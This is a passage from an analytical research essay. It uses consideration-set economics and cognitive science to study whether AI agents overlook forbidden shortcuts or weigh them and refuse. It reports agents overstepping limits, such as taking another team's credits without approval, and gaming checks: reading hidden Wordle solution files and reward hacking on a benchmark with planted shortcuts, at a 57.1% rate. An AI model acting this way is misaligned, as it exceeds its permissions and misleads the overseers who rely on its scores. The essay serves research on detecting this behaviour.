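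Expensive goods appeared on the screen more often, as they might in a shop that displays its most profitable products prominently. The researchers then set aside the record of what each student had seen and tried to recover it from the choices. They estimated their model by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values that make the observed choices most probable, and by indirect inference, which picks the values whose simulated choices best reproduce the asymmetries in the real ones. Indirect inference shows more directly whether the asymmetries contain the information needed to recover what the students saw.

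| Method | Effect of a dollar on liking | Effect of a dollar on appearing | Liking for product 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, assuming students saw all ten goods | −0.054 | – | −1.411 |
| Consideration model, maximum likelihood | −0.196 | 0.137 | 1.465 |
| Consideration model, indirect inference | −0.157 | 0.133 | 0.613 |
| Using the true sets | −0.173 | 0.150 | 0.368 |

The standard model estimated the students' dislike of high prices at less than a third of its true strength. Students bought expensive goods fairly often because they saw them often, but the model attributed these purchases to indifference to price. It also made product 1 look unpopular relative to product 10, the reference good, because the shop display rarely included product 1. Both consideration estimates corrected the direction of this error, although their figures for rarely shown goods were imprecise.

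This is good evidence that choices can reveal hidden consideration sets when the model of consideration is correct. The computer generated the sets using that model, so each good appeared independently, with a probability that depended on its own price. The experiment therefore tested whether the method works with real people's tastes, but not whether real attention follows the model.

### Why people keep their insurance plans

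Nobody knows which plans the people in the Medicare data actually considered. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl studied 79,286 people who had an average of about 12 plans to choose from. Their decisions to switch were almost three times as sensitive to the premium of their own plan as to the premiums of rival plans. This asymmetry would arise if an increase in their own premium prompted some people to start considering other plans.

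The combined model implies that only about 15% of people considered any plan but their own in a given year, and that those who did looked at about seven. If everyone had compared every plan, the hassle of getting used to a new one would have to be equivalent to losing $1,224 to explain how few people switched. Allowing for inattention lowers that figure to $287.

The two explanations predict different results from a policy that moves people to the cheapest plan but lets them return to their old one. In the full-consideration model, everyone goes back, so the policy achieves nothing. In the combined model, 96% of the people it moves stay in the new plan. The average gain is only $46 per person, because for some people the hassle of changing plans outweighs the savings. Moving only the 24% whose savings outweigh the hassle would gain them $479 each. Nobody had tried the policy when the paper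 appeared, so these figures are predictions that depend on the model being right.

### No estimate for an unused shortcut

The formula for waking up divides by the share of option j. If an agent never uses a shortcut at any of the costs a researcher tries, both price effects and the share are zero, so the formula gives 0/0. The formula for φ has the same problem, because making an unused shortcut prohibitively costly does not change how often the agent takes the default.

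Rare use is almost as bad. If an agent uses a shortcut in about 2% of runs, dividing by 0.02 multiplies any measurement error by 50. Suppose a researcher runs the task 1,000 times unchanged, 1,000 times with a slower workflow and 1,000 times with a slower shortcut. The estimated change in consideration would have a standard error of about 0.5, which is larger than the 0.3 in the insurance example.

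A researcher could instead measure waking up through a second honest method that the agent uses more often. In the simplest model, an agent that wakes up considers every option, so evidence from this method that the agent woke up would imply that it also considered the shortcut. But that inference assumes what the researcher wanted to find out.

The approach cannot be used in some cases. Patel (2025), in *Price-Based Attention and Welfare*, points out that the theorems need at least three options when one of them is an outside option, such as buying nothing, whose price is always zero. For an agent, giving up is often an outside option of this kind. Patel studies people with the same preferences who each ignore any product above a personal price limit. With one product and an outside option, this model can reproduce any choices that a standard model attributes to differences in taste.

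If 40% of people buy a product at $10 and 25% buy it at $20, perhaps only 25% think it is worth $20. Or perhaps everyone thinks it is worth that much, but 75% never look at products that expensive. Similarly, if an agent uses a shortcut less often when the shortcut takes more commands, the agent may dislike the extra work, or it may be less likely to think of the shortcut.

### Oversights that do not depend on price

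*Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (Bhattacharya and Martin, 2026) proves that price effects are symmetric whenever people's consideration sets do not change with prices and a dollar is worth the same to them whichever option they choose. An agent that misses a shortcut in 98% of runs, whatever the costs, will therefore show the same symmetry as one that considers every option. Symmetric price effects are not evidence of full consideration, even though asymmetric effects can be evidence of incomplete consideration.

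Bhattacharya and Martin also find, as Allen did, that an overlooked option can look the same as a strongly disliked one. They prove that, as long as consideration sets stay fixed, an economist who knows how choices respond to prices and incomes can still calculate how much a tax hurts people without knowing which options they considered. But someone predicting what an agent will do after it discovers a shortcut cannot treat an overlooked option as a disliked one.

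A large enough subsidy can help distinguish people who didn't consider an option from those who considered and rejected it. If almost everyone who considers the subsidized option chooses it, its share of choices approaches φ, the probability that it is considered. For an agent, the equivalent would be to make the shortcut so rewarding that the agent almost always uses it when it notices it. If use then levelled off at 30%, φ would be about 0.30, provided that the reward didn't draw attention to the shortcut. This method fails for an agent that refuses to break the rule however large the reward.

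### Asymmetry when everyone considers everything

The more serious objection is that asymmetry can arise without inattention. Bhattacharya and Martin describe a population in which everyone considers all three options, but money left over after the purchase is worth more to people who choose option 1 than to people who choose option 2 or 3. This creates an income effect, meaning that people's choices depend on how much money they have.

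Suppose everyone considers all three options, which have shares of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and leftover money is worth 1.5 times as much with option 1 as with the others. Raising the price of option 2 then increases option 1's share at a rate of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Raising the price of option 1 increases option 2's share at 1.5 times that rate, or 0.09. A researcher who treated option 1 as the default would calculate (0.09 − 0.06)/0.3 = 0.1 and wrongly conclude that raising its price made more people consider the other options.

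Repeating the calculation with option 3, if its price could also vary, would again give 0.1 and so would not reveal the mistake. To find it, the researcher would have to notice that the answer changes with the price of option 2, which should not happen if only the default's price affects waking.

Agents have no income in this sense, but they may still weigh the same cost differently for different options. Ten extra minutes on the official workflow only delay the agent, but on a forbidden shortcut they also give a monitor more time to catch it. The shortcut's cost would then matter more, which could hide a real increase in consideration. To check for this, a researcher could vary both costs while having the agent explicitly compare the two routes before choosing. Any remaining asymmetry would have to come from something other than overlooking the shortcut.

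### Ranges instead of single numbers

Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, assume much less about consideration. They require only that everyone considers at least some known number of options, which must be two or more. This allows for people being more likely to consider the options they like, and for one option drawing attention to another.

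If people consider at least three of five options, each must end up with one of their three favorites, because someone who misses their top two will still see the third. The share of people who choose an option therefore cannot exceed the share who rank it in their top three. Many different preferences can satisfy such limits, so the method usually gives a range of possible preferences.

Barseghyan and colleagues applied this approach to 111,890 American households that chose among five deductibles for car insurance. A deductible is the part of a claim that the customer pays, so a household's choice is some evidence of how much it dislikes risk. They expressed the average dislike of risk as the amount a household would pay, beyond the expected loss, to avoid a 10% chance of losing $1,000.

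| Assumption about consideration | Average amount |
|---|---|
| Each household considers at least three deductibles | $62 to $307 |
| Each deductible has its own independent φ | $211 to $216 |
| Random sets, with all sets of a given size equally likely | $115 to $117 |

These are 95% confidence intervals. The last two rows look far more precise than the first, but they contradict each other, and both lie within the first row's range. Most of their precision comes from assumptions about attention that the choices did not confirm. Even under the weaker method, more than three in four households must have considered only some of the deductibles for the model to explain their choices.

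The method is less helpful for agents. If an agent might consider only its default, the minimum number of options it considers is one. Barseghyan and colleagues state that a researcher then can't learn anything about preferences from the choices without being able to limit how often this happens. Assuming that an agent always considers at least two options doesn't help when the menu contains only an official workflow and a shortcut, because that is the same as assuming the agent always considers the shortcut.

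If an agent considers at least two of its four options and takes the one it likes best, it never takes its least favorite. So if it follows the workflow in 98% of runs, the workflow is not its least favorite in at least 98% of runs. It could still prefer the shortcut in all of those runs if it never considered it.

### Blocking the official route

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) changed the costs of real options for agents. They built seven computer tasks, each with an official workflow and a shortcut. In one task, a team is about to run out of cloud-computing credits. The agent can scale down the team's services and request an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval.

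Each task came in eight versions, and ten models attempted every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. Agents used the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. This figure includes two versions in which the rules allowed the shortcut, so it isn't purely a rate of rule-breaking. Shortcut use also varied widely between models. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none.

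| Change to the task | Change in shortcut use, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Blocking the official route | +15.7 |
| Permitting the shortcut | +6.2 |
| Making the rule vague | +4.8 |
| Describing success as critical | 0.0 |
| Adding a threat to survival to the critical version | −0.5 |
| Making a permitted shortcut useless | −7.6 |

Blocking the official route raised shortcut use from 4 of 210 runs to 37. An agent that would normally follow the workflow to the end seems to start looking for alternatives when it finds that the workflow fails, and then discovers the shortcut. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had language models review the 86 cases. The models confirmed 83 as shortcuts aimed at the task, and in 74 of those the agent had tried the official route first.

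But blocking the official route also removes an option the agent may have preferred. One possible agent considers the shortcut in 2% of normal runs and 18% of blocked runs, and takes it whenever it considers it. Another considers the shortcut in every run but nearly always prefers the official route. When that route is blocked, it has to choose between the shortcut and leaving the task unfinished, and it takes the shortcut 18% of the time. Both agents fit the rise from 2% to 18%, and both would try the official route first.

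Higher stakes had no comparable effect, but this does not decide between the two explanations, because the official route still worked in those versions and neither agent had much reason to leave it. There were also only 4 shortcuts in 210 runs on each side, which is enough to rule out an effect as large as that of blocking, but not a doubling of the rate.

Some other evidence suggests that willingness matters. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated the blocked version of three tasks with the two Gemini models, which used the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. When the researchers added a reminder to report problems instead of breaking the rules, the models used it in only 4 of 18. The reminder is unlikely to have made the agents less aware that a shortcut existed, so it probably made them more reluctant to use it. It may also have led some of them to stop searching sooner.

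GPT-5.5 is a clearer example. In one blocked run of the cloud credits task, it reported that the team was still 500 credits short and explained that it had not transferred credits because this required the finance department's approval. It had evidently considered the shortcut and refused, which we could not have inferred just from the fact that it took no shortcuts in 168 runs.

The experiment also lacks the second price effect that the formulas require. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did not gradually vary how easy a forbidden shortcut was to use, and making it easier, by any amount, would not match the complete loss of the official route. They also caution that the blocked version combines the block with the means to get around it, so the size of the effect is specific to these tasks.

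An experiment closer to the insurance example would slow the official workflow by ten minutes in some runs and speed up the shortcut by ten minutes in others. An agent that considered both routes, and cared equally about time on each, would increase its use of the shortcut by the same amount in both cases. If shortcut use rose from 2% to 10% when the workflow was slower, but only to 3% when the shortcut was faster, that would be evidence that delays on the official route prompt the agent to look for alternatives.

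## Reports, eye movements and recall: evidence from people

Researchers who study people can measure the consideration set more directly than by inferring it from choices and prices. They can ask buyers what they considered, track their eyes while they choose, or have them recall every option that came to mind. But what people report, look at and remember depends partly on what they like, so none of these methods cleanly separates consideration from preference.

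### Asking people what they considered

The simplest method is a survey. Carson and Louviere (2014), in *Statistical properties of consideration sets*, describe the usual versions, in which researchers ask buyers to list the products they considered, tick them on a list, or rate each one. Some researchers instead count every brand a household bought in the past year. Punj and Brookes asked new-car buyers to name up to six cars they had "seriously considered buying" besides the one they bought.

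That wording gives people a reason to leave out cars they thought about and quickly dropped. Carson and Louviere argue that the problem is general, because people typically do not recall or report options they were unlikely to choose. Suppose 400 of 1,000 shoppers compare a certain oven with others, and 60 of them buy it. The consideration probability φ is then 40%, and the conditional choice probability s* is 15%. If all 60 buyers report considering the oven, but only 140 of the 340 who rejected it do, the survey gives a φ of 20% and an s* of 30%. Both pairs multiply to 6%, the oven's true share of purchases, so a researcher could not detect the mistake from sales figures.

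Carson and Louviere's main objection is that using the reported sets to estimate preferences introduces a form of selection bias. Suppose people dislike high prices. An expensive oven then gets onto a shopper's list only if she finds something else about it especially appealing, which the researcher may not have recorded. The expensive ovens on people's lists are therefore unusually attractive in other ways, and people choose them fairly often. A researcher who analyzes only the listed ovens will conclude that price matters less than it does.

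To see how large the bias could be, Carson and Louviere simulated 200 consumers choosing among 25 options with three attributes, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. They kept an option in a consumer's set only if its value to that consumer exceeded a cutoff. An analysis of all 25 options estimated the effects of the three attributes at 0.52, 0.37 and −0.85. When the sets held about four options, the estimates shrank to 0.32, 0.18 and −0.47, although the simulated tastes were the same.

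The bias would disappear if options entered the sets at random, or if the unobserved causes of consideration and choice were unrelated. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl assume the second condition, but Carson and Louviere find it implausible. They mention a safer use of the lists, which Horowitz and Louviere proposed in 1995. It assumes that the person prefers each listed product to each unlisted one. This is sensible if the same preferences determine both the list and the purchase, but then the list is evidence about preferences and doesn't show which products the person didn't notice.

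### Seen, and reported as not considered

*Seen but not considered?* (Edenbrandt, Lagerkvist and colleagues, 2022) compared what people said they had considered with where they had looked. It estimates that about a third of respondents chose in two stages, first narrowing down the products and then comparing those that remained. The two measures of consideration differed substantially, and many of the product types that people said they had not considered received more rather than less visual attention.

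Edenbrandt and colleagues suggest that stated consideration may partly measure preference. Someone who says "I didn't consider that one" may mean that she looked at the product and disliked it, but a researcher who takes her answer literally will classify her as unaware of it. The same ambiguity could affect an agent's statement that it did not consider a shortcut.

### Three seconds to choose a snack

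Eye tracking avoids the problem of wording. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011), in *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, gave 41 hungry Caltech students three seconds to choose a snack from 4, 9 or 16 pictures on a screen. The students had rated the snacks beforehand. Each student made 75 choices, and the researchers then picked one of those choices at random and let the student eat that snack.

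| Snacks on the screen | Average number looked at | How often students chose the best snack they had looked at | How often they would have done so by picking at random among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.3 | 76% | 30% |
| 9 | 4.9 | 73% | 20% |
| 16 | 5.5 | 69% | 18% |

The students chose well among the snacks they had seen, but they missed many good ones. With 16 snacks on the screen, they looked at about a third of them and saw the best one in only 43% of trials. They were only slightly more likely to look at snacks they liked. On a scale where 0 is the average snack in the display and 100 is the best, the snacks they looked at scored about 7 to 10.

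Position mattered much more. Students chose the snack in the center of the nine-item display almost 60% more often than snacks elsewhere, although the researchers placed the snacks at random. Choices scored 91 on the same scale when a student's best-liked snacks happened to be where that student looked most, and 30 when the worst-liked snacks were there.

Random placement helps separate φ from s*, on the assumption that it changes which snacks a student sees but not which ones the student likes. This is an example of what economists call an exclusion restriction, the assumption that a variable affects consideration but not preference, or the reverse. It may not hold perfectly here. Reutskaja and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which looking at an item for longer affected how people valued it, so a central position could also slightly increase liking.

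### Why looking is not considering

Looking at an option gives the chooser information to compare it with others, but the chooser may never make the comparison, or may drop the option before choosing. In the snack experiment, students chose the best snack they had seen in 83% of trials when it was the last new one they looked at, but in only 37.6% when they had looked at four others since. Reutskaja and colleagues think the students sometimes forgot where the earlier snack was and so could no longer easily pick it.

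People can also judge an option a little without looking directly at it. The students' slight tendency to look at better snacks suggests that they had screened some of the others with their peripheral vision. People may also look closely at a product to decide whether to rule it out, which could explain Edenbrandt and colleagues' result. Of the four meanings of "noticed", a look establishes that the option was in the person's input and makes it likely that they encoded it, but does not establish that they weighed it.

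People's preferences can also affect where they look. Yang, Toubia and De Jong (2015) argue that if consumers search strategically to make a better choice, their eye movements should contain valuable information about what they want. For example, a vegetarian may never see the steak on a menu because her preference leads her to skip the meat page. The search in the snack experiment was close to random partly because the students had three seconds and could not predict where anything would be.

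### When an option is not worth evaluating

The vegetarian saves time by skipping the meat page. In 1990 John Hauser and Birger Wernerfelt turned this kind of economy into a rule. A consumer adds option j to the consideration set if

E[value of the best option, with j in the set] − E[value of the best option, without j] > cost of evaluating j.

Here E means the average the consumer expects before evaluating anything. Suppose each brand of coffee is equally likely to be worth $10 or $4 to a shopper today, independently of the others, and she can find out which only by examining it. With one brand she expects $7. With two she expects $8.50, because she gets $10 unless both are worth $4. A third brand raises this to $9.25 and a fourth to about $9.63. If examining a brand takes effort she values at 50 cents, the third brand is worth adding because it gains her 75 cents, but the fourth, which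 gains her only about 38 cents, is not.

Under this rule, an option can be missing from the consideration set because the chooser would never take it or because it seems unlikely to be worth the effort. Suppose an agent has no objection to shortcuts but thinks there is a 1 in 50 chance that the documentation contains one that saves ten minutes. It expects to gain 12 seconds from a search that takes 30, so it doesn't search. If the official workflow breaks down and a shortcut would now save an hour, the expected gain rises to 72 seconds and the search becomes worthwhile. A second agent would refuse any forbidden shortcut, so it gains nothing from evaluating one and won't search even if a search takes one second.

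In ordinary runs, both agents have a φ of zero. Making the search easier, or the official route slower, changes the first agent's behavior but not the second's.

Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and John Leahy published a more general theory in 2019. Their chooser knows what is on the menu but is unsure how good each option is, and can pay to find out more. The cost is proportional to the reduction in uncertainty, measured with Shannon's entropy formula. The best plan often excludes some options in advance, and the consideration set consists of the options that the chooser sometimes takes. With a default of known value u(0) and one uncertain alternative x, the chooser ignores x if

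E[e^((u(x) − u(0))/λ)] ≤ 1,

where λ is the price of information. If x is either two units better than the default or two units worse, and λ is 1, the chooser ignores x unless the chance that it is better exceeds about 12%. If information costs half as much, the threshold falls to about 2%. A small change in the cost of checking can therefore bring an option into the set even though the chooser's values have not changed.

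This theory defines the consideration set to exclude any option the chooser never takes. So an agent that examines a shortcut in every run and always refuses it would count as not considering it. The theory is useful for explaining why choosers limit their attention, but not for distinguishing refusal from oversight.

Both theories also leave a puzzle, because the chooser needs a rough idea of an option's value to decide whether the option is worth evaluating, even if the chooser has not yet thought about it.

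### Old favorites come to mind

Morris, Phillips and colleagues propose in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value* that people get a rough idea of an action's value from experience. The mind stores an average of how good each action has been in the past, which they call its cached value. Cached values bring a few candidates to mind with little effort, and the person then works out which one suits the present situation. For example, a cook may think of steak for dinner because it has usually been good, then reject it because tonight's guest is a vegetarian.

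They first simulated the advantage of this arrangement. A chooser has 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Evaluating an action takes one unit and performing it takes 25. A chooser that evaluates every action has time to perform only the best one, while a chooser that relies entirely on habit performs 41, many of them mediocre. Unless past and present values matched perfectly, the most rewarding policy was to bring between 2 and 12 candidates to mind and evaluate only those.

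To test whether people do this, Morris and colleagues needed situations in which the usual favorites were poor choices. They asked participants to imagine that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid seeds, moist food and anything that needed much chewing. Participants had 30 seconds to choose a dinner. They then listed every food that had come to mind, including those they had rejected at once, and rated how much they generally liked each one and how well it suited the restrictions.

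The analysis included 185 people. Of the foods that came to mind, 66% scored above the midpoint for general liking, but only 49% did for suitability. Of the foods people chose, 85% scored above the midpoint for suitability. An increase of one standard deviation in general liking predicted a rise of 0.47 standard deviations in the estimated chance that a food came to mind, compared with 0.16 for suitability. Once a food had come to mind, general liking did not detectably make people more likely to choose it. Results were similar in a version where 90 people chose a meal for a friend on crutches. In another version, with 105 people, general liking predicted which foods came to mind better than how often people ate them did.

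These studies rely on recall, so Carson and Louviere's objection applies to them. If participants forgot the foods they disliked and quickly rejected, their lists would make general liking look more important than it was. Morris and colleagues chose recall because asking people to think aloud might have disturbed their decisions. They also had to infer the probabilities, because nobody can list all the foods a person might have thought of.

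The next experiments used a known menu, the twelve months of the year. Participants first learned a random point value from 1 to 12 for each month. They were then told that these points were irrelevant and asked to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet. In three experiments, which analysed 324, 373 and 326 people, each standard deviation increase in a month's old points raised the odds that it came to mind by roughly 26%, 16% and 32%. The lower end of the confidence interval was only just above zero each time, so the effect is fairly well replicated but could be tiny. Among the months people thought of, the old points had no detectable effect on which one they chose, whereas each standard deviation increase in the third letter's position in the alphabet multiplied the odds of a month being chosen by about 33.

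It's less clear that a bad history keeps an option out of mind. In the months experiments, the very worst months came to mind somewhat more often than this pattern predicts. In a follow-up with 1,787 people, the months earned points for half the participants and lost points for the other half. The months' old values affected which ones came to mind in the first group but had no detectable effect in the second. A memorably harmful option may come to mind because it stands out, even if the person doesn't want to take it.

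### When immoral acts seem impossible

Moral judgments appear to have a similar effect. In *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*, Phillips and Cushman (2017) report that adults often treat immoral and irrational events as impossible by default. Phillips describes the main comparison in *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible* (TheScienceBreaker). Participants read short stories, such as one about a person whose car breaks down on the way to the airport, and judged which of 144 events were possible. Some events were ordinary, such as taking a taxi. Others were immoral (hijacking a car), irrational (selling the car for a ride) or physically impossible.

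Half the participants had 1.5 seconds to answer, and the other half had as long as they wanted. People with unlimited time rarely called the immoral and irrational acts impossible, but those under time pressure did so almost 40% of the time. Judgments of ordinary acts hardly changed, so the rushed participants were not answering "impossible" to everything.

A skeptic could object that "you can't hijack a car" often just means that you shouldn't, and that people in a hurry answered the moral question. Phillips's account on the blog Imperfect Cognitions (2017) gives some reason to doubt this. The effect also appeared, though more weakly, for irrational acts, and the researchers found a similar pattern when they asked what someone "could", "might" or "may" do. But "could" and "may" can be moral words too, so these findings don't fully answer the skeptic.

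Watkins and Brandt (2019) replicated the effect in a preregistered study, *The moral landscape of war*. The effect varied with how immoral the act was, for example between killing a person and torturing a child. They also expected people to judge differently in a war setting, where killing enemy combatants is permissible, but the setting did not change judgments as predicted. This may be because quick judgments draw on how bad killing usually is, much as the dental patients drew on their usual tastes.

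These experiments told participants about each act before asking whether it was possible, so they show that people quickly dismiss immoral acts, but not whether people would have thought of those acts themselves. In *What Comes to Mind?*, Adam Bear and others tested more directly what occurs to people. They asked for the first quantity that came to mind for everyday activities, such as the hours of television a person could watch in a day. The answers fell between what people thought was average and what they thought was ideal. A second experiment varied the distribution of times that people in an invented setting spent on an activity, and its results also supported the idea that what comes to mind depends on both what is likely and what is good.

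If an option's likelihood and goodness multiply to determine how readily it comes to mind, it can be missing because it is obscure or because it is objectionable. On scales from 0 to 1, an obscure but harmless method that scores 0.1 for how common it is and 0.9 for how good it is has the same weight, 0.09, as a common but objectionable one that scores 0.9 and 0.1. Someone who observed only how often each method came to mind could not tell which was which.

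The influence of ideals also depends on the question. In *The Development of the "First Thing That Comes to Mind"* (2025), ideals influenced the first thoughts of both children and adults when the question had a positive focus, but neither group showed the effect when the focus was negative. The effect of goodness on what comes to mind therefore varies with what a person is trying to do.

### When "did not think of it" overlaps with "would not do it"

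Values can keep a person from thinking of an option, so that she never has to refuse it. A driver on the way to the airport may never think of hijacking a car, and her values may be the reason. Describing her only as unaware of the option would omit the more important fact that she would refuse if a passenger suggested it.

However, a value that keeps an option from coming to mind need not make someone refuse it once it is suggested. Suppose a man dislikes porridge, so he doesn't think of it when deciding what to eat after dental surgery. In Morris and colleagues' studies, general liking had little influence once participants were choosing among their candidates, so he may gladly agree if a friend suggests porridge. His dislike lowered φ but not s*. Training could in principle affect an agent in a similar way, making rule-breaking methods less likely to come to mind but leaving the agent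 willing to judge them only by how well they work. The agent would then behave well until a file or an error message mentioned such a method.

Morris and colleagues studied dinners and months, not wrongdoing, so their results do not show that moral objections stop mattering once an idea comes to mind. The driver's objection to hijacking presumably affects both whether the idea comes to mind and whether the driver would reject it. But an observer who knows only that a chooser's values kept an option out of mind cannot assume that the chooser would reject it after thinking of it.

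Three comparisons would help to separate these cases. They require some measure of what came to mind, such as recall in people.

| Why the option rarely comes to mind | An equally obscure but harmless option | Asked what a rule-breaker might do | Someone points the option out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chooser has no knowledge of it | Also rarely comes to mind | Does not name it | Response depends on its values |
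| The chooser knows of it, but it is obscure or seems not worth checking | Also rarely comes to mind | Can name it | Response depends on its values |
| Values keep it out of mind and would also lead to refusal | Comes to mind more often | Can name it | Refuses |
| Values keep it out of mind but would not lead to refusal | Comes to mind more often | Can name it | Often takes it |

The harmless option is the most informative comparison because it differs from the forbidden one in value but is equally obscure. Engländer and colleagues' AppWorld agent almost never used the harmless "solution" command, so an aversion to rule-breaking isn't needed to explain why an agent passes over an effective command. If agents used a harmless shortcut far more often than an equally visible forbidden one, their values would be a plausible cause, though the difference could arise either in which options they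 thought of or in which one they chose.

Asking a chooser about a rule-breaker tests what she knows without asking her to plan the act herself. In Medical Xpress' *The impossibility of immorality* (2017), Phillips suggests that people evaluate possibilities for their own actions in one way, which morality constrains, and anticipate bad behavior by others in another. A person who would never think of hijacking a car can still lock her doors against hijackers. This suggestion goes beyond the experiments, but it fits the finding that people who have time to reflect recognize immoral acts as possible.

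Another possible test is to give general permission, for instance by saying that any method is acceptable. If the forbidden option then came to mind more often, values had probably been keeping it out. If it did not, the result would be hard to interpret, because a filter based on past experience could persist after the rule that produced it was lifted. In the months experiments, old values still influenced what came to mind after people had learned that those values no longer mattered.

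### From people to other choosers

The statistical objection to stated consideration applies to any chooser, human or not, that is more likely to report an option when it likes that option. Researchers who analyze only the reported options will misjudge that chooser's preferences. The rules based on evaluation effort are nearly as general, but they apply only to a chooser that saves effort by leaving options unevaluated. An agent with plenty of time may not need to skip any.

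The experiments on what comes to mind are harder to apply to agents. *How we know what not to think* (Phillips, Morris and Cushman, 2019) reviews work across the cognitive sciences and concludes that the actions people consider by default are both likely and generally valuable. Morris and colleagues link cached values to dopamine circuits in the brain, which a language model does not have. Training with rewards does make a model more likely to produce text that earned rewards across many earlier tasks, so a similar effect is plausible, but researchers would have to test that hypothesis on agents.

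*Inverse option generation* examines whether ordinary people who hear that an uncommon solution came to someone's mind conclude that the person values such solutions. This inference is riskier when made about a language model. An obscure exploit may come up because the training text described it often, or because a warning against it had just appeared in the model's context.

Even in people, the filter is imperfect. Under extreme time pressure, participants still accepted the immoral and irrational acts as possible more than 60% of the time. The filter's failures also matter more for an agent that developers run thousands of times than for a driver whose car breaks down once. If a shortcut comes to mind in 2% of independent runs, there is an 87% chance that it will come to mind at least once in 100 runs.

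## What an agent's transcript shows about the options it noticed

An AI agent's transcript contains every command it ran and every file it opened. It often also contains a reasoning trace, the text a language model writes while working towards an answer or action. The transcript can therefore hold evidence about a shortcut that the agent never used. Researchers can read this evidence without asking the agent anything, whereas people have to remember what they considered.

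### Five signs, from weakest to strongest

In the cloud-computing task of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, an agent that is short of credits can take some from another team without the finance department's approval. Its transcript might contain any of these signs that it noticed this shortcut:

| What the agent does | Example | What this establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the file or page that reveals the shortcut | Displays every team's credit balance | The information was in its input |
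| Mentions the fact | Writes that another team has 900 unused credits | The network encoded the information |
| Describes it as something it could do | Writes that it could transfer those credits | It treated the transfer as a possible step |
| Compares it with the official route | Writes that a transfer would be faster than requesting an extension | It weighed the transfer |
| Declines it with a reason | Writes that it won't transfer the credits without approval | It weighed the transfer and rejected it |

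Only a comparison or a reasoned refusal shows that the agent considered the transfer in the sense that the choice models use. A refusal in the reasoning trace just before the agent's next command is good evidence that the agent weighed the shortcut while choosing. If the refusal appears only in the closing report, the agent may not have thought of the shortcut until it wrote the report.

A refusal is also evidence only about the option the agent refused. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that play text games and can access a simulated file system containing planted ways to cheat. In one game of Wordle, Gemini 3.1 Pro read the game's code and found that the program fills out short guesses with letters from the secret word. It ruled out this trick as against the rules and went back to ordinary guessing, but it also began investigating where the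 program stored the secret word.

### Opening a file, or never opening it

Agents open many files and act on few of them, so opening a file is weak evidence that an agent noticed an option in it. Engländer and colleagues looked at the Terminal-Bench runs in which the solution script appeared in gpt-oss-120b's input. The model then read or ran the script in 17.65% of these runs at low reasoning effort, 36.68% at medium and 45.69% at high, so the script's appearance alone was a poor guide to whether the model would do so. An agent's motive for opening a file may also be unclear. Roth and colleagues count reading a hidden solution file as cheating but concede that an agent may open files out of curiosity.

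The transcript is more informative if the agent never opened the file. If the agent could have learned of the shortcut only from that file, it did not notice the shortcut. This inference fails when an agent can guess that a shortcut exists. The agents in Ludwig and colleagues' work, for example, searched a project's local history for solutions that were not there.

Another Wordle experiment suggests that an agent can seem honest simply because it didn't look for a way to cheat. Roth and colleagues hid the solution file at six levels of difficulty and ran each model 30 times at each level. At the easiest level, the instructions told the agent where the file was. At the next, the file was in the agent's home folder, but the agent had to list the folder's contents to find it. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 cheated in every run at the easiest level and in none at any other level. Both models were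 able to cheat, and were willing to when the instructions gave the file's location, although they may have taken that as permission. The absence of cheating at the other levels is therefore poor evidence of restraint. The transcripts could help explain it by showing whether the models listed the folder and chose not to open the file, or never looked.

### Contacting sellers without comparing them

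An agent's messages are another sign of what it noticed. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market where some agents shop for customers and others represent businesses. A shopping agent might search for a Mexican restaurant with outdoor seating, receive a list of names and descriptions, and choose which businesses to message about prices and amenities.

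Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses in their search results, even when the list was long, but Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them. Bansal and colleagues call this list the "consideration set", but it is closer to the menu, because the agents asked nothing further about most of the businesses on it. The messages don't show the consideration set exactly either, because an agent may have noticed a restaurant, read its description and ruled it out without contacting it.

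An agent can contact a business without comparing it with others. In a separate test, Bansal and colleagues found that agents accepted the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the type of business. They conclude that the agents were settling for the first acceptable offer. An agent that messages 50 restaurants and pays the first to reply may have compared that restaurant only with buying nothing. If the transcript shows that the agent paid before a second proposal arrived, it cannot have compared the two proposals.

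### What agents wrote when they took a shortcut

BAITBENCH, the benchmark with planted shortcuts that inflate scores, provides the most detailed count of what agents wrote about a shortcut. In each of its three tasks, an agent receives a table with 50 numerical columns and writes code to predict a target value, aiming for the best possible score on a public test set. Prasad and colleagues then score the same code on a hidden test set where the shortcut does not work.

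The first task contains several rows from each user or device, some in the training data and some in the public test. The agent can look up the values it has already seen for the same user instead of learning to predict. In the second task, the public test rows are near-copies of training rows with the same target values, so the agent can copy the answers. The third task has no pattern to learn, because the labels are coin flips. An honest agent should get about 50% right, and an agent can reliably do better only by fitting its code to the public labels.

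Seven agents attempted each task ten times for every combination of three dataset sizes and two sets of instructions, which produced 1,258 usable runs. Two language models judged whether each run involved reward hacking, meaning that the agent raised its score without doing the intended task. Averaged over the two judges, the rate of reward hacking was 57.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%. The rate ranged from 16.3% on the coin flips to 82.5% on the data with repeated users. Both judges came from the same model families as some of the agents, but a judge from a family with no agent in the study gave a similar rate, 59.5%.

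The two judges agreed that 681 runs involved reward hacking. For these runs, another language model classified what the agent had written about its method.

| What the agent wrote | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Named the shortcut and presented it as a successful method | 291 | 42.7% |
| Questioned whether the method was valid | 113 | 16.6% |
| Raised only general concerns about overfitting or generalization | 225 | 33.0% |
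| Showed no awareness of a problem | 46 | 6.8% |
| Left no usable text | 6 | 0.9% |

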